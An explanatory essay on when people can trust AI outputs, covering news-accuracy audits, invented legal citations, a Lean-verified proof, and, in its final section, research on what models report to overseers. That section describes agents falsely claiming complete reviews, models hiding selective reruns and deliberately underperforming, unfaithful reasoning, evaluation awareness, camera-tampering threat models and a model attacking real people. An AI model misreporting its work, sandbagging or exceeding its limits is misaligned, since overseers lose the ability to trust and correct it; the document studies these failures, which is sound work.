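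The answers would be evidence about how people use the word "know", which is relevant because philosophers often appeal to what most people would say about a case. But the answers would not settle what knowledge is, because people also use the word loosely, as when a fan says "I just knew we would win" about a match his team lost.

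## Audits of everyday answers and cases checked independently

Questions in experiments may differ from the ones people ask in everyday life, so some organisations audit chatbots by asking the public versions everyday questions and grading the answers. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest audits of chatbots' answers to news questions.

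### News answers graded by journalists

For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in late May and early June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them, and counted an inaccuracy as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

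They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, but significant inaccuracies in only 20 per cent. Sourcing problems, such as a link to a page that did not contain the claim, affected 31 per cent, and 14 per cent left out context that readers needed.

Many of the inaccuracies were outdated facts. In late May, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Francis was the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot made the same mistake, even though its answer gave the date of his death. Both assistants could search the web, so web access did not guarantee an up-to-date answer.

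Error rates also varied between questions. The journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, but only 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The broadcasters rechecked the significant problems that their journalists reported, but apparently not the answers that the journalists passed, so the audit was probably better at removing false alarms than at finding missed errors. The models tested are also old, and there seems to have been no later round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures when the EBU called for new rules on AI in July 2026.

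A newer audit by Mirac Suzgun and James Zou, described in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), found much higher accuracy on a different kind of test. In February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reports in six languages. The best system answered 95.6 per cent correctly. Average accuracy was 79.3 per cent for Hindi and at least 88.9 per cent for each of the other languages. Accuracy fell by 16 or 17 points when the chatbots had to answer in their own words, so the multiple-choice format accounts for part of the high scores.

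Suzgun and Zou also altered some questions to include a slightly false detail. Four leading models had scored between 88 and 96 per cent on ordinary questions, but on the altered ones GPT-5 scored 19 per cent and Grok 4 scored 70. Grok 4 detected only 59 per cent of the false details, so at least 11 per cent of its answers were right even though it had not detected the error. These answers may not have been lucky, because Grok's search often found the correct facts anyway. If the search would have found them whatever false detail the question contained, the answer could not easily have been wrong.

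### True answers with the wrong sources

A chatbot can give a true answer and cite a page that does not support it. The EBU did not publish a count of such answers, but its figures imply that between 11 and 25 per cent of all answers had a serious sourcing problem and no significant inaccuracy. Overall, 31 per cent had a serious sourcing problem and 20 per cent had a significant inaccuracy. The lower bound assumes that every answer with a significant inaccuracy also had a sourcing problem (31 − 20). For the upper bound, 45 per cent of answers had a problem of any kind, so at least 6 per cent must have had both (31 + 20 − 45), which leaves at most 25 per cent with only the sourcing problem of the two (31 − 6).

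Some of these answers had no links. Others had what Yle's journalists called "ceremonial citations", which look like research but do not support the claims. ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF a detailed account of China's exports, with many figures that appeared in neither of its two sources. The journalist found it nearly impossible to tell which figures were true.

Another audit measured the combination directly. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, an article first published in The New York Times, describes how the company Oumi tested the AI summaries that appear above Google's search results. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the model. The share of correct answers rose from 85 to 91 per cent. But among the correct answers, the share whose links did not fully support them rose from 37 to 56 per cent.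 Multiplying these figures gives the following breakdown of all answers:

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the links fully support it | 54% | 40% |
| True, but the links do not fully support it | 31% | 51% |
| False | 15% | 9% |

The summaries therefore became both more accurate and harder to check. Google objected that the test questions came from a collection that contained mistakes and did not resemble ordinary searches. Oumi also graded the answers with its own AI, which can make mistakes. These objections apply to both rounds, so they cast more doubt on the exact percentages than on the direction of the change.

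Whether a true answer with a wrong source is a case of luck depends on how the chatbot arrived at the answer. Suppose a chatbot dates the Treaty of Nerchinsk to 1689 and links to a page about a different treaty. It may have learned the year thoroughly in training and added the link afterwards, in which case the link is useless but the answer could not easily have been wrong. But if it took the year from the linked page, where 1689 is the date of something else, the answer is true by accident, like the one from the badly copied table. Comparing answers with links, as Oumi did, cannot distinguish the two cases, but giving the chatbot an altered page and checking whether its answer changes could.

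The reader's reasons matter as well. If she believes the date only because she assumes the linked page confirms it, she is relying on a false premise, but the bad link does no harm if the chatbot's track record would have convinced her anyway. She may still lose a true belief if she opens the page, fails to find the year and concludes that the chatbot made it up.

The audit by Suzgun and Zou suggests how a chatbot can get a correct answer from the wrong source. Nearly a third of the errors occurred when a chatbot answered from a page on a similar topic instead of the relevant report. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors, but one model answered 10 per cent, using an English-language page that gave a range of 10 to 12. If the two pages had agreed, the model's answer would have counted as correct despite coming from the wrong page.

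A page that supports the answer may still be wrong. The BBC presenter Thomas Germain published a blog post saying he had beaten other technology journalists in a made-up hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, Google's summary listed him as the best hot-dog eater among them and cited his victory. Someone who checked the link would have found a page that supported the summary.

### Invented citations in court

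Courts provide another record of unsupported claims, because opposing lawyers and judges have reason to look up what a filing cites. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin started a public database of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*, in April 2025. It generally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI. By November 2026, it contained 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

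Numbers rose steeply until early 2026 and have since fallen, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. But we can't tell from these counts how often legal answers are wrong, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time, even though these tools retrieve real documents before answering.

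*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes errors that are harder to notice than the nonexistent cases in the most familiar entries. A model may cite a real case for a point that the case does not make, or cite a decision that a higher court has overturned. In the first situation, the point may still be good law. The lawyer then has a true claim with the wrong source, and will probably not find out unless someone reads the case.

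A conclusion can also be right when the support cited for it is false. AFP's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer who used Claude to write a motion to keep evidence out of a trial. The judge found seven quotations from earlier rulings that were invented or misrepresented. He fined the lawyer $1,000 but granted part of the motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite hallucinations because they were right on the merits. Such a lawyer may well have known he was right if he had also read genuine rulings that supported the motion, but if he had only the invented quotations, he was right by luck.

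After a clerk caught invented quotations in the first draft, the Louisiana lawyer asked Claude to fix them, then filed the result without reading it. In the 2023 case of *Mata v. Avianca*, which Magnus describes, two lawyers answered doubts about their citations by submitting copies of the rulings, which ChatGPT had also written. Both times, the lawyers went back to the model whose output was in question. Looking up the cases in a database of real rulings would have exposed the invented ones, regardless of the model's output.

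### A proof that a computer has checked

In November 2026, a much harder claim was checked far more rigorously. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day after several independent checks.

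Suppose we want to use Lean to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. By definition, the numbers are 2m and 2n for some whole numbers m and n, and we need a whole number k for which 2m + 2n = 2k. The proof sets k = m + n and uses the rule that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). Lean's kernel, a comparatively small program at its core, checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems. If a model had supplied k = mn instead, the kernel would have rejected the proof, however persuasive the accompanying explanation.

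The kernel cannot tell whether the theorem is the one that people had in mind. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ, which takes complex numbers as its inputs. It can be written as follows:

for every complex number s other than 1: if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½

If someone formalising the Riemann hypothesis accidentally added the condition that the real part of s is greater than 1, the new statement would be true only because it applied to nothing, since the zeta function is never zero there. Lean would accept a short, correct proof of it, but the Riemann hypothesis would remain open. People must therefore read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, including the definition of ζ. They must also confirm that the proof adds no axioms of its own and contains no placeholder for a missing step, which Lean can report automatically.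 These checks take expertise, but they require far less reading than going through 17 million lines.

The checking program could also have a fault, but running separate checkers on separate machines makes such a fault less likely to go unnoticed. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed the result with further computer checks, which also covered a later version of only 76,000 lines.

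Someone who has run the checker and read the statement doesn't need to trust Claude at all. Imagine a model that produces a correct proof only once in 100 attempts, and a checker that accepts every correct proof and one faulty proof in a million. The share of accepted proofs that are faulty is then

(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000, although the model is nearly always wrong. With a careless referee who accepts one faulty proof in 50, about two-thirds of the accepted proofs would be faulty (0.0198 ÷ 0.0298). A poor source can therefore lead to safe beliefs, but only if the check is good enough to make up for it.

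It also doesn't matter whether Claude has any knowledge to pass on, since a mathematician who runs Lean isn't relying solely on Claude's word. Most people will only read about the result in the news, and they rely on the testimony of mathematicians who know the theorem is true because they checked it.

### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

Claude's answer to an old puzzle in cryptography was even easier to check. Many secure internet connections use a type of equation called an elliptic curve. The US standard derives some of its curves from numbers called seeds, to prevent anyone from picking a curve with a secret weakness. But the National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explaining them, and critics suspected that it had tried many seeds until one produced a weak curve.

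People who searched for the origin of the NIST elliptic curve seeds relied on an agency employee's recollection that they came from a joke phrase. *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a Claude model had found, in under half an hour, that the seeds instead came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from the computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the solution, reproduced the result and described it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

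A person can check an answer like this by starting the generator from the proposed value and comparing its output with the published seeds. Each seed is 160 bits long, so it has 2¹⁶⁰ possible values, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. Even a search through every second of ten years, about 3 × 10⁸ starting values, would have only about a 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of matching a given seed by accident. Once the output matches, it no longer matters whether Claude reasoned well or guessed. Until then, readers had only Claude's answer and a conflicting human recollection, which was wrong in this case.

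The match establishes how the numbers were generated, but it is weaker evidence about intentions, because someone could have run the generator repeatedly and kept only the seeds they liked. The discovery makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible, but Valsorda's check does not rule one out.

### When the answer key is wrong

Checks can also fail by rejecting right answers. Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading expert up to a day. The model got the right final answer on 49. Several of its answers were first marked wrong because they differed from the experts' solutions, but the mistakes turned out to be in those solutions.

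Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose a key is wrong on four of 50 problems and a model is right on 49, including those four. The model would score only 45, and a grader who always sided with the key would be wrong in four of the five disagreements. With a weak model that got 20 problems wrong, most disagreements would be the model's errors.

Reviewing only the disagreements also misses problems on which the model and the answer key make the same mistake. This seems unlikely when a long calculation ends in a complicated formula, since two independent mistakes would rarely produce the same formula. It is more likely for news questions, where a chatbot and a journalist may both have read the same faulty report.

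A reader could also lose knowledge if an incorrect answer key contradicts the model's correct answer. Suppose a physicist works through the model's correct result and believes it, then learns that an expert's published solution differs. She now has a defeater. To recover her justification, she must find the expert's mistake or ask someone else to repeat the calculation.

### What a check costs

How much work it takes to get the independent support that Pritchard asks for depends on the subject:

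| Output | Check | Main effort | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | Run the checker | Reading the statement and definitions | The statement may not mean what people think |
| Origin of the seeds | Run the generator and compare | Very little, once someone has the answer | The intentions of whoever made the seeds |
| Physics calculation | Derive the result again | Up to a day of an expert's time | The expert may make a mistake |
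| Legal citation | Look up the case, then read it | Seconds to find it, much longer to read it | A later court may have overturned it |
| Medical judgement | Tests, a second opinion, following the patient | Days or months | Doctors may disagree, and recovery may have other causes |

The proof and the seeds were hard to find but comparatively easy to check, partly because Claude also did the extra work of writing the proof in Lean, which let a computer do most of the checking. Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary prose, and a specialist may need months to check a long one.

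The time needed to check a citation depends on what the lawyer wants to know. Free Law Project, the non-profit organisation for which Hicks writes, offers a tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in its records. Suppose a brief cites 30 cases, each lookup takes one minute and reading each case carefully takes 20. The lawyer can find the invented cases in half an hour, but needs another ten hours to find the misrepresented ones. If she stops after the lookups, she has good grounds for believing that the cases exist, but no new grounds for believing that they support her argument. To find out whether a case is still good law, she needs a different tool, called a citator, which tracks later decisions.

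Medical advice is harder to check because there may be no record to compare it with. If a chatbot tells someone with a headache to rest and she feels better the next day, the advice may have been right, or she may have been lucky that a dangerous condition had not yet got worse. A blood test or scan can settle some diagnoses, but whether she should have gone to hospital depends on risks that cannot be judged from one outcome. The Oxford study used the agreement of three doctors as its standard for the right level of care.

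Easy checks help only the people who make them, and users open few of the links that chatbots give them. But some checks can run without the user. An AI legal assistant could look up every citation before showing its answer, and a mathematical assistant could show only proofs that Lean has accepted. These checks would safeguard the user's belief even if she never thought of checking, just as the pharmacist who reads the chatbot's answers first safeguards the customer's belief.

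### Selected questions, successes and scandals

Audits report very different error rates partly because they use different questions. The EBU preferred topics that many of its broadcasters had covered, Oumi used a standard collection of factual questions, and Suzgun and Zou asked for precise details from BBC reports. Forum AI included questions about elections, and nearly 36 per cent of the chatbots' answers to those contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). None of these audits sampled ordinary users' questions, so none of the figures is the error rate for those questions.

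The court database records errors that someone noticed. An invented case is easy to expose, so it is likely to end up in a judge's ruling. A sound legal point with an irrelevant citation may draw no comment, so the database is likely to miss many of the luckily true claims that matter most here. It also depends on what people report to Charlotin and on how accessible a country's court records are. The United States accounts for most of the cases, but this doesn't show that American lawyers are more careless.

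The proof and the seeds became news because they succeeded, and neither report shows how often the same models produced faulty proofs or false historical explanations. A proof that Lean has verified is just as good if a thousand attempts failed before it, but the missing failure rate limits what a reader can conclude about the next answer. TheoPhysEval is more informative about that because it gives the number of problems as well as the number of successes, though it covers only well-defined calculations in one field. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows what the model can do with a checker, but it is very little evidence that the model will correctly recall the date of a treaty in an unchecked answer.

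## Evidence on what models report to their overseers

A mathematician who checks a model's proof in Lean doesn't have to take the model's word that the proof is correct. But most of the work people give to models ends with a message in which the model describes what it did. Suppose an engineer asks an agent (a model that carries out a long task with tools) to review 200 files for security problems, and it replies that it reviewed every file and found two problems. The engineer is the agent's overseer because she is responsible for its work. If she reads only this message, her belief about the review rests on model testimony.

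How to check such a report depends on its subject. The claim to have reviewed every file is about completed work, so the engineer can check it against a log of what the agent opened. The agent may also report its reasoning, for example that it rated a problem as minor because attackers can't reach the affected server. A log can't settle whether that was the reason, but the engineer can test it by telling the agent that attackers can reach the server and seeing whether the rating changes. A statement such as "I would tell you if I had skipped a file" describes a disposition, meaning how the model would behave in certain circumstances. To check it, someone has to create those circumstances or use evidence from inside the model to predict what it would do in them.

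### Accurate reports that hide faults

Suppose three hypothetical models each report on the same 1,000 tasks, 50 of which contain a fault. Model A reports "no fault" every time. Model B discloses 40 of the 50 faults and never raises a false alarm. Model C discloses 48 but also reports faults in 60 sound tasks.

| Model | All reports that are right | "No fault" reports that are right | Faults hidden |
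|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.0% | 950 of 1,000 (95.0%) | 50 |
| B | 99.0% | 950 of 960 (99.0%) | 10 |
| C | 93.8% | 890 of 892 (99.8%) | 2 |

Model A is right 95 per cent of the time, but its reports are wholly insensitive because it reports "no fault" whether or not there is one. An overseer who chose by overall accuracy would still prefer it to Model C, which leaves only two faults unreported. Model C has a real drawback, since she must investigate 108 reported faults to find 48 actual ones, but she learns something from its reports and nothing from Model A's.

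Model B looks excellent, yet it hides one fault in five. Its high accuracy comes mainly from the rarity of faults. If q is the share of tasks with a fault and d is the share of faults that the model discloses, then without false alarms

share of "no fault" reports that are right = (1 − q) ÷ (1 − q + q(1 − d))

With q at 0.05 and d at 0.8, this gives 0.95 ÷ 0.96, or about 99 per cent. If the company moves Model B to harder work in which half the tasks contain a fault, the figure falls to 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 83 per cent, even though d is still 0.8. An overseer therefore needs to know d as well as the overall accuracy.

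Even d is an average over different kinds of fault. Model B might disclose every fault except accidental deletions of data, which would then account for all ten that it hides. Its report of "no fault" would be perfectly sensitive to other faults, but she could learn nothing from it about whether the model had deleted data.

### Reports about completed work

Real agents can do far worse than Model B. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and ran each task 20 times per model. One model refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The files were always short enough for the model to take in all at once. A program searched the record of each run and counted a file as read if even one line unique to that file had reached the agent.

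By this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs, or 67.9 per cent. The final report falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 213, and disclosed it in only 152, or about one in five. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna.

An engineer might assume that a review was complete unless the agent reported a gap. If no agent that opened every file reported a gap, she would have been right in 366 of 988 cases (37 per cent). Even in those 366 cases, she would hardly have known that the review was complete, because the report would probably have looked the same if the agent had skipped a file.

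Agents that left files unread missed more defects. Each task contained between one and four planted defects, and agents that opened every file missed 32 per cent of them. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77 per cent, but they had warned their readers that the review was incomplete.

These rates don't describe ordinary work in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thorough reading, partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Another model classified each report's claims. Developers have also since released newer versions of several agents. But the tasks were feasible, and the prompts didn't pressure the agents to mislead anyone.

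In that respect the test differs from a common type of honesty benchmark, which first records a model's answer to a question and then presses the model to contradict it. Such a benchmark compares two statements by the same model, so a model that sincerely repeats an error can pass. It must also distinguish lying from being persuaded, since a model pressed toward a false answer may change its answer in private too. Comparing a report with a record of actions avoids both problems but works only for claims about actions.

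Research reports are harder to check in this way because they can mislead without containing a false sentence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises such a case, which the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. After the evaluators adjusted for speed and left out improvements that didn't count, Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

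Their write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If such a method beats the baseline half the time by luck, ten runs will include at least one apparent success about 99.9 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5¹⁰). In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all such research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it. This was one task with a handful of models, so it doesn't show how often write-ups mislead.

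A larger study supports the same conclusion. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*, researchers found integrity defects in 114 of the 135 papers by AI agents that they assessed, and judged that none met every criterion scientists had set. A reader who sees only the finished paper can't tell how many runs its author left out.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

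Fable 5's working notes were more candid than its write-up, which suggests that overseers should read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought, and call it faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

Asking a model opposite questions can reveal unfaithful reasoning. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine, and also yes when asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Danube, and gives figures to support each answer. Someone who asked only the first question would have a true belief and a plausible argument for it, but the model would also have answered yes to the opposite question. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies on standard tests without planting hints or altering the models' reasoning. Models trained to reason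 at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

Other researchers do plant hints. Suppose a hint changes a model's answer to 50 questions, and its reasoning mentions the hint in only 20 of those cases. The reasoning then leaves out a cause of the answer in the other 30. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a third method, which is to cut the reasoning short, reword it or insert a mistake, and then let the model continue. If the answer stays the same after a mistake that should have changed it, the text may not have determined the answer. This tests whether the answer is sensitive to a reason rather than to a fact. The test isn't conclusive, because the model may have noticed the mistake and corrected it without saying so.

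*Lie to Me* also cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models that don't reason at length, but it tested only hints in which the user suggests an answer. Faithfulness seems to depend on the task as well as the model, so a good result on these hints is limited evidence that an agent's stated reasons for calling a security problem minor are faithful. Stated reasons can also be genuine but incomplete. An overseer may read three true reasons for a decision and never learn about a fourth, without which the model would have decided differently.

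Unfaithful reasoning is harmless to an overseer who only wants to know whether the conclusion is true, if something else supports the conclusion, as with compiler hints that work despite a wrong explanation. It matters more when she uses that reasoning to predict what the model will do next.

### Training models to confess

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, because graders often can't tell finished work from work that a model merely describes as finished. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains a possible remedy that OpenAI has tested. After its normal answer, the model writes a confession that lists what a good answer should have achieved and states whether its answer achieved it. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and a model that confesses to cheating keeps the reward it earned by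 cheating.

The obvious worry is that a model which can fool the judge of its answers can also fool the judge of its confessions. Barak and colleagues reply that the truth is easier to get past a judge than an elaborate lie. In their example, a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming problem and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the tests, so cheating pays. When it comes to confess, a false denial might also succeed half the time. But an honest admission can point to the exact place where the program cheats, which is easy to verify. If the judge accepts such admissions 90 per cent of the time, honesty earns more. In general, training favours honesty if

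P(judge accepts an honest confession) > P(judge accepts a false one)

They tested this with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write texts with sentences of prescribed lengths, such as 12 and 18 words in turn. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to add "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training went on, the judge got worse at spotting failures in the answers. The same judge graded the confessions, yet they became more accurate until they were right nearly every time.

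In a later training run, Barak and colleagues looked at several kinds of bad behaviour that the confession training had not covered. The model became more likely to admit that the behaviour had made it fail an objective. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, because most of those confessions were already correct. One result appeared to get worse, in a test of whether models deliberately underperform. Under the test's instructions, a model scoring above 50 per cent would not be deployed. The model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explain that it had done so to stay below the limit.

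Confessions also fail more often when a model is confused than when it has broken a rule on purpose, because a model can't disclose a mistake it hasn't detected. Even honest answers to the form's questions may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. This evidence is early and comes from the company that developed the method.

Smyth and colleagues' results suggest that honesty learned in one setting may not carry over to another. OpenAI had earlier reported that training its o3 model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure reduced its false claims. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews. But those reports were ordinary final messages, so the figure doesn't show what a trained confession would have contained.

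Tests of confession also need to include honest responses for comparison. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), researchers ask a model whether its last response contained inaccurate statements or left out key facts, and classify the reply as a confession or not. A model that confessed after every response would flag all its own falsehoods, but its confessions would be as uninformative as Model A's constant "no fault".

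We don't yet know whether a confession draws on anything beyond the written record. The confessing model has the same parameters as the model that did the work, and it can use internal states that never appeared in the text. It might therefore be capable of introspection, meaning it could learn about itself in a way that an outside reader can't. For future work, Barak and colleagues propose comparing a model's confessions about its own work with its confessions about another model's work. If the model did better on its own work, and both sets of work were equally hard to judge, that would be evidence of introspection. If it did equally well on both, its reports about its reasoning might be no better than a careful outsider's guesses.

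### Eliciting latent knowledge

Confession training assumes that a judge can recognise the truth once the model points it out. Sometimes people can't, even though the model has the information. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in 2021. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses without stating it. Christiano's talk *Eliciting latent knowledge*, announced by Gerlach, gives the example of a video model that works out the positions and speeds of objects because this helps it predict the next frame.

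LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains why such information could matter for safety. Suppose a model predicts what cameras will show, and a planning program uses its predictions to find actions whose results look good on camera. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The model may represent the tampering to predict the pictures correctly, but a person looking at the pictures would see nothing wrong.

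Developers could train a second model, a reporter, to answer questions about what the predictor represents. Say that the camera watches a jewel in a museum, and that people look at the pictures and mark each of the reporter's answers as right or wrong. Training could produce a reporter that translates what the predictor represents, or one that imitates what people would believe:

| Situation | What people believe | Translating reporter | Imitating reporter |
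|---|---|---|---|
| Jewel present, camera working | Present | "Present" | "Present" |
| Jewel stolen, camera working | Stolen | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| Jewel stolen, camera showing old pictures | Present | "Stolen" | "Present" |

When the camera works, people mark both reporters' answers as right. When it shows old pictures, they mark the false answer as right and the true one as wrong, so training favours the imitator. *How is the Alignment Research Center trying to solve Eliciting Latent Knowledge?* explains that saying what people would believe wins their approval more consistently than telling the truth, because people are sometimes mistaken. Collecting more answers of the same kind doesn't help. If the camera works in 990 cases out of 1,000, the imitator is right at least 99 per cent of the time.

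ARC thinks the main difficulty is learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's. We can also interpret the problem as a failure of sensitivity, though this is not ARC's own interpretation. The museum's director believes the jewel is in its case because the reporter outputs that it is. If a thief had taken the jewel and left the camera showing old pictures, the reporter would have given the same output.

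However, Nozick's variation condition concerns only the closest situations in which the belief is false. In a museum that faces only clumsy thieves, the closest theft might happen in full view of the camera. The imitating reporter would then reveal it, so the director's belief would be sensitive. But the planning program searches for actions that look good on camera, so if it chooses a plan that loses the jewel, the plan will probably also hide the loss. In the closest situation where the jewel is missing, the pictures would then still show it. On this interpretation, optimising for what people can see makes their beliefs insensitive, even if the reporter has not changed.

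The problem arises only if the predictor represents the relevant fact. If the predictor has no information about the tampering, no reporter can reveal it. When people can check the facts later, for instance by opening the case, they can correct some of the misleading labels.

### Reports about dispositions, and models that suspect a test

A model's statements about what it would do, or about what it thinks is harmful, can differ from what it does. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the test it was taking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, later recreated the situation in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also often reasoned,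 on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models.

The model's direct answers were apparently correct, so an overseer could have learned from them whether an attack would be harmful, if that was all she wanted to know. But she would often have been wrong to infer that the model would therefore refrain from attacking.

Testing behaviour instead of asking about it has another difficulty, evaluation awareness, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines as a system's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

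Anthropic tried to measure how often a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than just considering it, by examining the model's internal states during its own audits. According to cheema, internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

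An invented example shows why the size of the effect matters. Suppose a model discloses 99 per cent of its mistakes when it suspects a test and 80 per cent when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 96 per cent of test runs but in only 10 per cent of real tasks. The shares of mistakes that it discloses are then

in tests: 0.96 × 0.99 + 0.04 × 0.80 ≈ 98.2%

in real use: 0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 81.9%

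The share of its mistakes that the model hides is about ten times as large in real use as in the test. This is a problem of safety in the philosophical sense. In a test, "I made no mistakes" may be true, and the model would have admitted a mistake if it had made one. But an overseer who trusts the same report in real work relies on a basis that could easily mislead her, because there the model will usually not suspect a test.

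Testers could compare the two kinds of run. Among 1,000 test runs that contain a mistake, the model would have no suspicion in about 40, and it would hide the mistake in about eight of those. But 40 runs give only a rough estimate, and the testers would have to detect suspicion that the model never states.

Evaluation awareness does no harm if the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, which cheema calls evaluation invariance and Anthropic encourages in its guidelines for Claude. It also casts more doubt on some results than on others. If models are more honest when they suspect a test, Smyth and colleagues' count of misleading reports is a minimum, and good results need more support than bad ones. Suspicion can also make behaviour worse, as when Mythos 5 treated real people as part of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take harmful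 behaviour seriously even if the model reasoned that nothing was real.

A model's reasoning may become less informative to overseers who depend on reading it. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from UK AISI's tests that many of the properties that help overseers catch unwanted behaviour are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Knowing from imperfect reports

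An overseer can gain knowledge with the help of an imperfect reporter if something else would catch its errors. Model B gives 960 reports of "no fault", of which ten are false. Suppose the overseer also runs an independent check that finds nine of every ten faults and raises no false alarms. It will catch about nine of the ten false reports, leaving one among 951, so about 99.9 per cent of the remaining reports are true. As in Goldberg's milk carton case, a belief can be safer than the statement it began with, although it now rests partly on the check. The check helps much less if it also misses the data deletions that Model B hides.

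Good checks already exist for completed work. Smyth and colleagues identified all 622 misleading reports by comparing them with a record of what each agent had read. With such a record, an engineer can find out whether an agent opened 200 files without rereading them. The record must come from software that the agent can't alter, and it shows what reached the agent but not how the agent interpreted it. Agents reported a planted defect 83 per cent of the time when all the evidence for it had reached them, and 2 per cent of the time when some or all of the evidence had not. The engineer can therefore know from the record that the review was complete, but not that it found everything.

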